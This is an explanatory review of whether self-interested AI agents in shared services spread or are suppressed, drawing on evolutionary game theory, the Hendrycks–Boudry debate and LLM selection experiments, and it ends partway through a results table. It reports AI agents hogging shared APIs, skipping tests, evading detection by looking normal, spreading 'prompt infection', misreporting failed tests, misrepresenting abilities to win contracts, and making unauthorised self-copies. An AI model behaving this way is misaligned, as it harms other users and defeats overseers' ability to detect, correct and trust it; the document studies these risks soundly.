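# Whether Self-Interested AI Agents Sharing a Deployment Environment Would Spread or Be Suppressed

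## Selfish agents, shared environments and what it means to spread

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking its own actions, such as editing files, calling web services, placing orders and sending messages. Many agents now work for different people in the same codebases, markets and computing systems. In these shared deployment environments, what one agent takes or leaves undone affects the others. Evolutionary biologists and economists have long studied when individuals that gain at others' expense become more common and when scarcity, monitoring, reputation or punishment keeps them rare, and the same question now arises for AI agents.

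*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many assistants, each with a different user, sending requests to one API, the interface through which programs use an online service. The API has a rate limit, a cap on how many requests it will serve in a given time. Each assistant can send requests as fast as possible or hold back so that the service stays responsive. A single greedy assistant gets its user quicker answers and slows the others only slightly. If too many are greedy, the service throttles its traffic and everyone waits, including the greedy assistants. The assistants are anonymous, have no channel for agreeing on limits, and act too quickly for users to approve each request. Better technical skill would not solve this, since every assistant may already know how to operate the API.

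*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets up a shared environment in the laboratory. Five agents handling images, text, video, code and voice request computing power from one server, and a rule cuts every allocation once their combined demand passes a threshold. Willis and colleagues give a real-world example, in which crawlers collecting training data for language models competed for downloads and accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline.

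Larger services are under strain too. Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, reported in August that a new traffic peak at the code-hosting platform GitHub had caused "capacity failures" and an outage. Earlier in the year, the technology writer 宇航猿 (2026), in *GitHub，被AI 打穿了*, put the platform's traffic at 275 million commits (saved changes to code) in a single week, against about a billion in all of 2025, and linked the growth to AI agents. GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, blamed its outages on fast-growing load, tight coupling between services and weak protection against misbehaving clients. These reports show that the platform is crowded, but not that selfish agents caused the crowding. The outage of 9 February, for instance, followed GitHub's own decision to refresh a cache every two hours instead of every twelve.

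### What "selfish" means

Biologists define selfishness by a behaviour's effects. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) classifies social behaviour by who gains and who loses, measured in offspring over a lifetime. Selfishness benefits the actor and harms the recipient, altruism does the reverse, mutual benefit helps both, and spite harms both. Intentions play no part, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* notes that some of the most striking altruists are insects, which presumably have no conscious thoughts. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies this usage to AI. On that account, a system that automates a task and leaves a person jobless often behaves selfishly without any selfish intent.

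In everyday speech, selfishness is a motive. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich would call an AI system selfish in this fuller sense if its unconditional goals included its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, regardless of what its designers wanted. The assistant that floods the API doesn't need such a goal, since it may just be following an instruction to finish quickly.

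"Selfish" can also have the sense it has in "selfish gene", where it is a metaphor for anything that persists because copies of it keep appearing. Boudry and Friederich remark that the genes of cocker spaniels are selfish in this sense, since they produce the floppy ears that lead people to breed more cocker spaniels. A trait can therefore do very well under selection without harming anyone, as accuracy and politeness would if they won an assistant more users.

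From here on, unless stated otherwise, a selfish agent or defector is one whose behaviour raises its own payoff and harms the others in its environment, whatever its motives. A cooperator takes a loss or forgoes a gain in a way that benefits the others. Payoff means whatever the situation rewards, such as speed, profit, computing power or finished tasks. An observer can often apply this definition from logs alone, without determining the agent's motives. However, the definition groups malicious agents with careless ones and with those that obey their users to the letter, and the remedies for these may differ.

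It also leaves open on whose behalf the agent is selfish. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. The assistant serves its user faithfully but keeps those tables from other diners. When an agent acts for someone, its "own payoff" therefore usually includes that person's, and perfect loyalty to users does not remove the conflict between them.

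The opposite case is collusion. Pricing agents that keep prices above the competitive level are cooperating with one another, but their customers pay more. Whether an agent is a defector therefore depends on which group counts as "the others", and a measure that makes agents cooperate more with one another can make them worse for outsiders. In the models below, "the others" are the agents that share the resource.

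### Four ways a behaviour can spread

A behaviour spreads when the share of agents that behave that way rises. If the total number of agents on a service doubles and the number of greedy ones doubles too, greed has not spread, even though the service now carries twice as much traffic from greedy agents.

Users can raise the share of selfish agents by switching to whatever agent works best for them. In Willis and colleagues' model, users tell one another which model they run, what general attitude they asked it to take and how well it has performed. They do not pass on the detailed strategy, because the person deploying an assistant usually cannot see it. Someone could therefore adopt a selfish agent knowing only that it gets results.

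Developers carry behaviour from one generation of systems to the next. Hendrycks observes that they build new agents by customising old ones, and that even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Selection at this stage can also make a behaviour less common. Hammond and colleagues list regulators, developers and consumers among those whose choices determine which models people use, ban or copy.

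Agents can imitate one another without a person deciding that they should. A coding agent might read in a shared log that another agent skipped the slow tests and finished first, and then skip them too.

Programs can also replicate themselves. Boudry and Friederich apply to AI the distinction between domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control, and feral ones, which have regained control of it. They regard AI systems so far as domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. Systems that copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, would be feral. Text can replicate even when no program does. Hammond and colleagues describe "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction causes each agent that reads it to forward it to others. The share of agents that misbehave then grows while the total number stays the same.

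How an agent spreads determines what it must do to succeed. If users choose which agents to use, an agent spreads by pleasing them or seeming to. If developers choose, they can reject an agent that users like. A self-copying program can spread without pleasing anyone, as long as it can find machines to run on.

### Three games

Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each participant gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive a payoff of R, and two defectors each receive P. If only one player defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the values 20, 11, 5 and 0 for T, R, P and S. With these values, defecting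 earns a player 20 instead of 11 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 5 each instead of the 11 each they would have got by cooperating.

The public goods game extends the problem to any number of players. Each of n players has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The total contributed is multiplied by k and divided equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. Each player receives k/n for every unit contributed by the group, plus 1 if it kept its own unit. Willis and colleagues set k to 2.

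With four players, each contribution of 1 is doubled and split equally, so each player gets 0.5 from it. If all contribute, each gets 2. If one player keeps its unit, the other three contributions return 1.5 to each player, so the cooperators end with 1.5 and the defector with 2.5. If nobody contributes, each player keeps its 1. In a group of 64 with the same multiplier, a contributor gets back 2/64, or about 0.03, from its own unit instead of 0.5.

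| Payoff per player, contributions doubled | 4 players | 64 players |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 2 | 2 |
| The lone defector | 2.5 | 2.97 |
| Each cooperator beside a lone defector | 1.5 | 1.97 |
| Nobody contributes | 1 | 1 |
| Own return from contributing 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Gain from defecting | 0.5 | 0.97 |

Full cooperation is worth just as much in the large group, and a defection still destroys one unit in total, but the loss is spread across more agents. In the group of four, each companion loses 0.5 when one agent defects, which they are likely to notice. In the group of 64, each loses only 0.03, while the defector keeps almost the whole unit. The dilemma exists only while the multiplier k is between 1 and the group size n. If k were larger than n, each contributor would get back more than they put in, and nobody would have a reason to hold back.

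A common-pool resource game adds a stock that regrows but can run out, such as a fishery or, loosely, a service that recovers when traffic eases. In Willis and colleagues' version, a restrained player takes 1/(2n) of the current stock each round, where n is the number of players, and an intensive player takes twice that. The remaining stock s then grows to s + 2s(1 − s/K), up to the capacity K. Suppose there are four players and the stock starts at its capacity of 16. If all show restraint, each harvests 2, leaving 8, and the stock regrows to exactly 16. If all harvest intensively in the first round, each gets 4 and the stock is permanently exhausted.

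The lone defector harvests 4 in the first round while the others harvest 2, and the stock recovers only to 13.5. If it keeps defecting, the stock gradually falls towards about 7.1. From the thirteenth round, the defector harvests less than the 2 per round it would have had if every agent had shown restraint, but it always harvests twice as much as each of its neighbours. An agent that considered its long-run interest might stop defecting, but a user who compared agents by what they harvested in the last round would still pick the defector.

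### From payoffs to shares

The games fix what each choice pays. How a population changes depends on a further rule that turns differences in payoff into changes in share. The standard one for very large populations is the replicator equation. For cooperators, in the form that Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give it, the equation is

dx/dt = x(πC − M)

where x is the share of cooperators, πC their average payoff and M the average payoff of the whole population. A type that earns more than average gains share, in proportion to the size of its advantage and to how common it already is.

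Suppose that 90% of a large, well-mixed population cooperates in the four-player public goods game, where well-mixed means that groups form at random. A player then expects 2.7 cooperators among its three companions. A cooperator adds its own contribution and earns 3.7 × 0.5 = 1.85. A defector earns 2.7 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.35. The average payoff is 0.9 × 1.85 + 0.1 × 2.35 = 1.90, so the cooperators' share changes at a rate of 0.9 × (1.85 − 1.90) = −0.045. Over one unit of time, treated as a single step, cooperators fall from 90% to 85.5%. The next step takes them to 79.3%. In groups of 64, the first step takes them to 81.3%.

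The cooperators' share keeps falling because the defectors' advantage is 0.5 at every mixture. As it falls, the average payoff drops from 1.90 towards 1. Defectors end up earning less than the cooperators did at the start, but they still spread because the equation depends only on who earns more at each moment. This result assumes random grouping. With enough assortment, a tendency of like to meet like, cooperators receive more of the benefits that other cooperators create and can earn more than defectors.

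Traulsen and Hauert interpret the equation as describing either genetic reproduction, at a rate proportional to an individual's payoff, or cultural imitation, where individuals copy better-performing behaviour with a probability proportional to the expected gain. So even though assistants do not reproduce, much of the mathematics carries over from animals to users choosing software.

Real populations are finite, and copying is noisy. The usual way to represent payoff-biased imitation is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics. One individual compares itself with another picked at random and copies the other's behaviour with probability

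p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βg))

where g is the other's payoff minus its own and β, the intensity of selection, measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0 the decision is a coin toss. For the gap of 0.5 between a defector and a cooperator in the four-player game, β = 1 gives a 62% chance that a cooperator copies the defector and a 38% chance that a defector copies the cooperator. At β = 10 the figures are 99.3% and 0.7%. A low β suits users who hear only vaguely how well other people's assistants perform; a public leaderboard would push it up.

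Unlike the Fermi rule, which describes persuasion, the Moran process describes replacement. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, produces a copy that replaces an individual chosen at random. Fitness is f = 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff from the game and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the payoff affects fitness. In a population of 20 agents, 18 of them cooperators, playing in random groups of four with w = 1, each agent's companions come from the other 19, so cooperators earn 1.84 on average and defectors 2.42. The number of defectors then rises with probability 11.5% per step, falls with probability 8.7% and otherwise stays the same, so defectors can still die out by chance despite their higher payoff.

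These rules only redistribute existing behaviour, so a strategy that dies out never returns. This limitation matters for agents that can reason. Traulsen and Hauert contrast these rules with "innovative" dynamics, in which an individual works out the best reply to its circumstances and adopts it even if nobody else uses it. A language model that can infer that flooding an API would benefit it can start doing so without copying another agent.

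### Invasion, fixation and coexistence

A type invades when it can start out rare in a population of another type and become more common. It reaches fixation when it makes up the whole population. Under the replicator equation, a lone defector among cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma is certain to invade and reach fixation. In a finite population, neither outcome is certain. If payoffs make no difference, a single newcomer among N individuals takes over with probability 1/N, because each individual's copies are equally likely to eventually fill the population.

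Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived a formula for these probabilities under the Fermi rule. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 among 20 individuals, each of whom plays all the others. Chance alone would give a newcomer a 5% probability of taking over. Under weak selection (β = 0.01), the formula gives a lone defector a 19% probability and a lone cooperator 0.4%. At β = 0.1, the defector's probability is 88%.

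Under weak selection, a single selfish arrival usually disappears. But if each arrival has a 19% chance of taking over, ten separate introductions into an all-cooperator population give about an 88% chance that at least one takes over. A service open to new agents every day is likely to get many such introductions.

With other payoffs, defectors and cooperators can coexist stably. Suppose a broken test suite blocks two coding agents, and repairing it is worth the trouble even for an agent that has to do it alone. Each agent would rather leave the repair to the other, but does better to cooperate if the other defects. The payoff order is now T > R > S > P, which defines the snowdrift game. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperators and defectors both average 2.5 when each makes up half of a large population. Whichever type is rarer earns more, so the population returns to this even mix after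 a disturbance.

Chance eventually ends coexistence in a finite population. Traulsen and colleagues found that in a snowdrift game among 20 individuals, starting with anywhere from roughly 25% to 75% cooperators, cooperators reached fixation about 15% of the time at β = 0.05 and about 2% of the time at β = 0.1; otherwise, defectors did. Fixation can take extremely long, because the average time to reach it grows exponentially with population size. If new variants keep arriving, there is no final state, and the shares fluctuate around some level.

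A third pattern appears in the stag hunt, where R > T > P > S and the best choice is to do what the other player does. Cooperation grows if the share of cooperators starts above a tipping point and collapses if it starts below, so the same agents under the same rules can end up in opposite states.

For someone who runs a shared service, the long-run share of defectors usually matters more than whether they ever disappear. Suppression therefore means keeping selfish behaviour rare or unprofitable, and a stable mixture with 3% defectors can count as success. In the public goods game with groups of four, any measure that lowers a defector's payoff by more than 0.5 per round gives cooperation the higher payoff, so cooperators spread under the replicator equation. In a group of 64, the reduction has to exceed 0.97.

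## The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks predicts that selfish agents will spread even if nobody sets out to build them. He reasons that natural selection applies to AI agents, that competition will make selection stronger than people's efforts to steer it, and that selection usually produces selfish behaviour. Critics have challenged all three claims, and much of the dispute is about who decides which agents get copied.

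### Variation, inheritance and unequal success

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how many successors they leave, and successors tend to resemble the individuals they came from. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three. Companies, armies and private users will adapt their agents to different needs. More accurate or efficient agents will win more users, and developers will build later agents on the successful ones. Web browsers evolved in this way without reproducing as animals do. Internet Explorer lost its users to better rivals, and Microsoft moved on to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

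To extend Darwinism beyond biology, Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of any trait z from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄

Here w is the number of successors an agent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between an agent's trait and that of its successors. Cov(w, z) is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. E(wΔz) measures the average change in the trait during copying, weighted by the number of successors each agent leaves.

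Suppose that 50 of 100 assistants are greedy, and that over a month each greedy assistant leaves an average of 1.2 successors and each restrained one leaves 0.8. If copying is exact, the next generation contains 60 greedy assistants. If developers retrain a fifth of the greedy assistants' successors to show restraint, it contains 48. Selection still raises the greedy share by 10 percentage points, but retraining lowers it by 12. Lewontin's conditions do not determine whether either effect is positive or negative, so a population can meet them all while greed declines.

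Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet these conditions, but consider them a low bar. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case, because they replicate but do not mutate. AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways:

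| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Undirected mutation and recombination | Deliberate changes, along with trial and error |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Also from rival companies and unrelated products |
| Choice of what to keep | No one plans it | Developers, buyers and regulators choose |

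Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less effect when companies borrow freely from one another, because lines of descent mix. But borrowing can also make a behaviour spread faster, since a developer can copy one part of a rival's agent, such as its method of getting round a rate limit, without copying the rest.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with foresight steer the process. These people can choose which changes to make and which results to keep. The choice of what to keep matters more, because breeders can get docile animals even from random variation if they breed only from the docile ones.

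### Competition and human control

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken this control. Companies that hand more decisions to AI agents will beat their cautious rivals, and owners will stop checking an agent that has run for months without needing correction. Some owners will also loosen their agents' rules. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told to obey it, and will generally perform better. Hendrycks sees a similar trade-off in the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers of later deep-learning systems gave up much of this transparency for better performance.

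Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and one that neglects safety can lose its business. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

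Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, which fail in a limited number of well-understood ways. AI can cause many kinds of harm, and engineers have little insight into how deep-learning systems work. They compare this to plant breeding before modern genetics, when breeders selected for visible traits and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. They argue that poor understanding makes accidents more likely but does not make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

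The aviation comparison works because passengers bear much of the risk of a crash, so they have good reason to avoid unsafe airlines. A greedy assistant benefits its user and spreads the harm thinly across strangers. Competition can therefore make agents safer for the people who choose them but worse for everyone else, unless regulation or liability shifts the burden back to those who benefit.

### Selfishness and domestication

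Hendrycks begins the case that selection usually produces selfishness with an example from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are ready to mate again sooner. A gene for sparing all cubs would soon become rare. Hendrycks argues that, in the same way, owners will be slower to retire an AI agent embedded in their daily operations than one they can easily switch off. Agents that deceive people or acquire resources may also outlast those that do not.

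Cooperation evolves too, but Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind it will protect people. Reciprocity benefits both sides only while each has something to offer, and very capable AIs may need little from humans. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they share genes, would not extend to humans and might lead AIs to favour their own kind. Hendrycks places more hope in incentives, artificial consciences and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters.

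These arguments concern how AIs will treat people. Hendrycks thinks it is reasonable to expect AIs to reciprocate among themselves and exclude humans. The arguments therefore leave open whether cooperators or defectors will spread among agents that share a server or a codebase.

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for a narrower one. The broad definition, Lewontin's conditions, covers both wild and domesticated animals. Blind selection in the wild often produces selfishness, but breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. As long as people decide which AI systems to develop and release, they can likewise select against selfishness and deceit.

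Domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Docile AI can also be dangerous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich on the risk of domination, but warns that sycophantic chatbots can reinforce their users' delusions.

Docility towards users also does little to protect other people who share a service with them. The domestication reply is therefore some reason to expect that agents will not turn on their owners, but a weaker reason to expect that they will leave enough of the service for others.

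A selfish agent might also work out what its selectors want and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. In a Darwinian account, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

Misleading behaviour can spread without a selfish motive. Hendrycks notes that an AI can win users merely by appearing useful. If a company keeps the coding agents whose reports look most successful, agents that leave out failed tests may spread even though none of them set out to deceive anyone.

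Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion in one case. They would expect AI systems to evolve drives for dominance and self-preservation if the systems copied themselves without supervision, with variation, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Even without human control, this evolution would not necessarily be blind, since sufficiently intelligent systems might plan it themselves.

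### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI may soon become capable of Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

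The distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral AI, but the three researchers are less confident in breeding. Farmers have selected animals for traits that do not make them harder to control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape their control.

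Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater ability does not bring a desire to dominate. Chess programs now far surpass grandmasters, yet they have not become harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, whereas an agent that can write code and call online services might use greater ability to get round a limit simply because that helps it finish a task.

The PNAS paper also questions whether anyone controls AI reproduction as a whole. In passages that Boudry quotes, it points out that people can cheaply copy and modify openly released models, and that a developer may select for docility but platforms may later select for engagement or evasion of filters. Boudry answers that many breeders with different aims are still breeders. He notes that thousands of people bred dogs and crops without coordinating, and this produced diversity. If companies breed manipulative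 AI, he argues, the harm comes from human purposes, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

This reply is more about what causes the behaviour than how often it occurs. An agent that a company deliberately breeds to evade filters is as much a defector, judged by its effects, as one that arose by accident. The cause does affect the remedy, since a regulator can fine a company but not a program that copies itself.

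Attempts to control selfish agents can also favour those that evade control. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compare this with the evolution of resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. Suppose that 90% of assistants are restrained and leave an average of 0.8 successors each. Another 9% are greedy and would leave 1.2, but an operator detects and removes half of them, which reduces their average to 0.6. The last 1% are greedy assistants whose traffic looks normal, so they still leave 1.2. After twelve generations, the detectable greedy assistants have fallen from 9% of the population to about 0.1%, while the hidden ones have risen from 1% to 59%. An operator who counted only detected cases would think the policy was working.

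The example assumes that hiding has no downside and that detection never improves. Boudry accepts that imperfect eradication would favour evasive systems, but expects defenders to adapt, as they have in the long contest with computer viruses. Neither side has won permanently, and the contest has not produced a truly catastrophic outcome.

The two sides also interpret current technology differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly selects a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to modify it and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see such methods as moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry regards the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding, because people choose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have descendants.

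In July 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism with the researchers' reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also report that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting security weaknesses. They argue that these abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible, though they do not attribute the abilities to evolution. Because the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society, they call for regulation before the evidence is conclusive.

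Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm, citing countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots although COVID-19 itself caused far more clots. Boudry adds that breeders have nearly always judged animals by their outward traits. Both sides support measures against self-replicating agents, and they disagree mainly about how close uncontrolled evolution is. Self-copying brings it closer, but evolution also requires the copies to vary, pass on their differences and succeed at different rates.

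Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an audit to make the distinction between breeder and ecosystem measurable. Auditors would check five things:

- whether a system can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in later versions
- how new variants arise
- what makes some variants more successful than others
- which outside systems it can reach

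An ordinary company that rewrites its agents' prompts every week and keeps the most profitable versions already has inheritance, variation and selection, even though its staff still control the copying.

### A market that favoured useless agents

Most of this debate is about whether evolution will make AI selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject that focus in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. An October 2026 experiment provides a small example of harmful behaviour spreading among agents with no selfish aims.

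In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, or piece of text, they produced.

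An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model write a variation of that agent's prompt. Nobody told the agents, or the model rewriting their prompts, how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not plan to exploit the rules.

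Both markets put the initial agents under heavy pressure. In the market that fined errors, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, and at the initial 37% it lost an average of 215 units per round. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent could afford 100 tokens per answer, and one that used the initial average of 309 would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a condition without selection, in which they removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They repeated each condition ten times.

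| Average over ten runs | Fines for errors | Charges for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Initial agents with surviving descendants | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The condition without selection helps separate the effect of the market from that of rewriting. Accuracy in that condition rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but the rewriting model may have tended to write prompts that encouraged fuller working. Selection may therefore explain only part of the increase to 94% in the market with fines, although final accuracy there was significantly higher than without selection. Final token use did not differ significantly between those two conditions. In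 the market that charged for tokens, both accuracy and token use ended significantly lower than without selection.

Accuracy collapsed because writing out the steps helps the model solve such problems but uses tokens. Agents whose prompts discouraged this were charged for fewer tokens, so they survived longer and their prompts were more likely to be copied. One late prompt began "You are a silent calculator", whereas one in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from a single initial agent.

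Biologists call traits correlated when they change together because of a shared underlying cause. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was 0.78 even without selection, so the markets did not create it. Token use directly reduced the number of successors an agent left, while accuracy had no direct effect. But more accurate agents tended to use more tokens, so accuracy had a negative covariance with the number of successors in the Price equation.

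Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents with the selfish ones Hendrycks describes, but stress that none pursued its own interest. These agents do not fully fit the definition of a defector used here, because they harm customers rather than other agents. The experiment was not a social dilemma, and its agents could not communicate or trade, so it cannot show whether selfish agents would exhaust a shared resource, or whether reputation or punishment among agents would stop them.

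The collapse also depended on customers paying in full for wrong answers. Suppose a market applied both the experiment's token charge and its fine for errors. A more accurate agent, with the final averages from the market with fines, would lose 373 units per round. A less accurate one, with the final averages from the market with token charges, would lose 510, so the more accurate agent would have the advantage. With the same token charge, accurate agents would have the advantage if the expected fine per error exceeded about 337 units. If customers fined agents 500 units for each error they found, they would need to find about two-thirds of all errors to give accurate agents the advantage.

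Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market with both charges. They used only one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings in a pilot. They expect poor agents to do worse where customers check the work, but note that customers in some fields cannot or do not check it.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe two experiments in which competition led to more clearly harmful behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to compete for an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased as well. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

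These agents changed through training or self-revision, not because some survived and others did not. But the bidding experiment weakens Boudry's claim that how well a deployed model deceives does not affect whether it spreads. If customers keep and copy the agents that win contracts, successful misrepresentation can help an agent spread.

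## Selection experiments with language-model agents

Several research groups have tested whether selection favours selfish agents by putting selfish and cooperative agents in one population and letting the more successful type replace the other. In most of these experiments, a language model receives the rules of a game and an instruction about attitude, such as to be aggressive or cooperative. It describes a strategy in plain language, which a model then turns into a short program. The programs play one another, and their payoffs determine how common each attitude becomes, according to a rule such as the Moran process or the replicator equation.

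A model that chooses each move separately can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying its last move. Having the model write its strategy as a program before the game avoids this weakness. It also lets researchers run thousands of games with little compute and inspect a strategy before using it. However, the program can respond to other players only in ways the model wrote into it.

The attitude is an instruction to the agent, and the agent's behavior may differ from it. In some of these experiments, agents instructed to be selfish cooperate a good deal. Such an agent counts as a defector here only if its play harms the others.

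### Repeated games between two agents

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every model and style of prompt. Twelve agents, each assigned one of these attitudes, all played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. For each match, an agent drew a strategy at random from the set for its attitude. A Moran process then replaced one agent with a copy of a successful one, and this cycle repeated until all twelve had the same attitude.

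If attitude made no difference, each type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which is 33% with four agents of each type. With the basic prompt, aggressive agents took over in only 14% of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the other runs ended in cooperation whether cooperative or neutral agents won, because neutral agents cooperated with each other and with cooperative agents in about 99% of rounds.

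Aggressive agents did badly because their partners could retaliate. Many cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Defecting against such a strategy earns 2 extra points once, but then often leads to long runs of mutual defection. The average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o were:

| | Against an aggressive agent | Against a cooperative agent |
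|---|---|---|
| Aggressive agent earns | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative agent earns | 1.55 | 3.00 |

An agent does best by matching its opponent's type, as in a stag hunt. Repetition has therefore turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game with a tipping point. With four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents average 2.08 per round and cooperative ones 2.47. With eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, the aggressive and cooperative agents both average 1.94. Aggressive agents took over in 66% of runs from this second mix, close to their 67% share of the starting population.

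Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of runs with the basic prompt that ended with all agents aggressive, all cooperative or all neutral. The first two rows come from the original experiment. In the last column, each move had a 10% chance of being switched by mistake.

| Model | Four of each type | Eight aggressive, two of each other type | The same, with mistakes |
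|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 / 53 / 33 | 66 / 19 / 17 | 59 / 20 / 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 49 / 47 | 36 / 24 / 40 | 41 / 20 / 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 49 / 49 | 12 / 47 / 41 | 60 / 23 / 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 49 / 48 | 24 / 38 / 38 | 61 / 23 / 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 42 / 45 | 36 / 32 / 32 | 63 / 20 / 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 53 / 45 | 22 / 38 / 40 | 52 / 25 / 23 |

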